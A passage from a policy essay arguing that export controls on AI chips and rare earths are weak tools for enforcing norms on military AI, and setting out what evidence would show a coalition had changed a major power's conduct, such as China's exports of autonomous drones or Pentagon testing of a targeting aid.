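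Other countries also depend on China, which refines most of the world's rare earth metals. These go into motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. After China announced broad export controls on them in October 2025, China and the United States reached a truce within weeks. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The truce did not address either country's conduct in war. A coalition that restricted supplies to China over military AI should expect China to respond in kind, and some members would suffer more than others.

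Controls meant to win a technology race are also weak as enforcement because they give the target little reason to behave better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the United States as the global leader and justifies the rule by American national security. It doesn't name any conduct that China could change to get the chips back. If China's army tested every system and published the results, the restrictions would presumably remain, because they are aimed at what China could do with the chips. Other governments also have little reason to see the controls as anything but American self-interest, particularly when the United States sells some of the chips for a share of the revenue.

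American officials can fairly reply that denying a rival the means to build dangerous weapons protects others whatever the motive. In the compliance condition, such controls reduce what a state can gain from a breach rather than threaten it with a penalty. But they restrict every use of the chips, including uses that no norm forbids. To enforce a norm, a coalition would have to tie at least some restrictions to a specific act, publish its evidence, and promise to lift those restrictions when the act stopped. It would also have to apply the same test to its own members. That would be awkward for a coalition led by the United States, which hasn't endorsed the latest REAIM document.

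### Evidence that would show a coalition can change a major power's conduct

Falling imports or more expensive drones would show only that a coalition had constrained its target. A claim that it had changed the target's conduct would have to pass something like Pape's three tests. Suppose China was exporting drones that chose human targets without an operator. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could offer to license a stated number of AI chips each year if China stopped, and warn that they would withdraw the licences if it started again. If exports ended within a year, wreckage from China's customers' wars confirmed this, and no military threat or fall in demand explained the change, that would be good evidence that the offer had worked. If China resumed sales after the coalition let the licences lapse, the causal link would be even clearer, but the norm itself would look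 weaker.

A case against the United States would be more persuasive still, because nobody could mistake it for part of the American race with China. For example, European governments might keep an American targeting aid off their shared networks until the Pentagon let them see its test results. If the Pentagon had previously refused such requests, but then handed over the results and fixed the faults the Europeans found, a coalition would have changed how the strongest military power uses AI.
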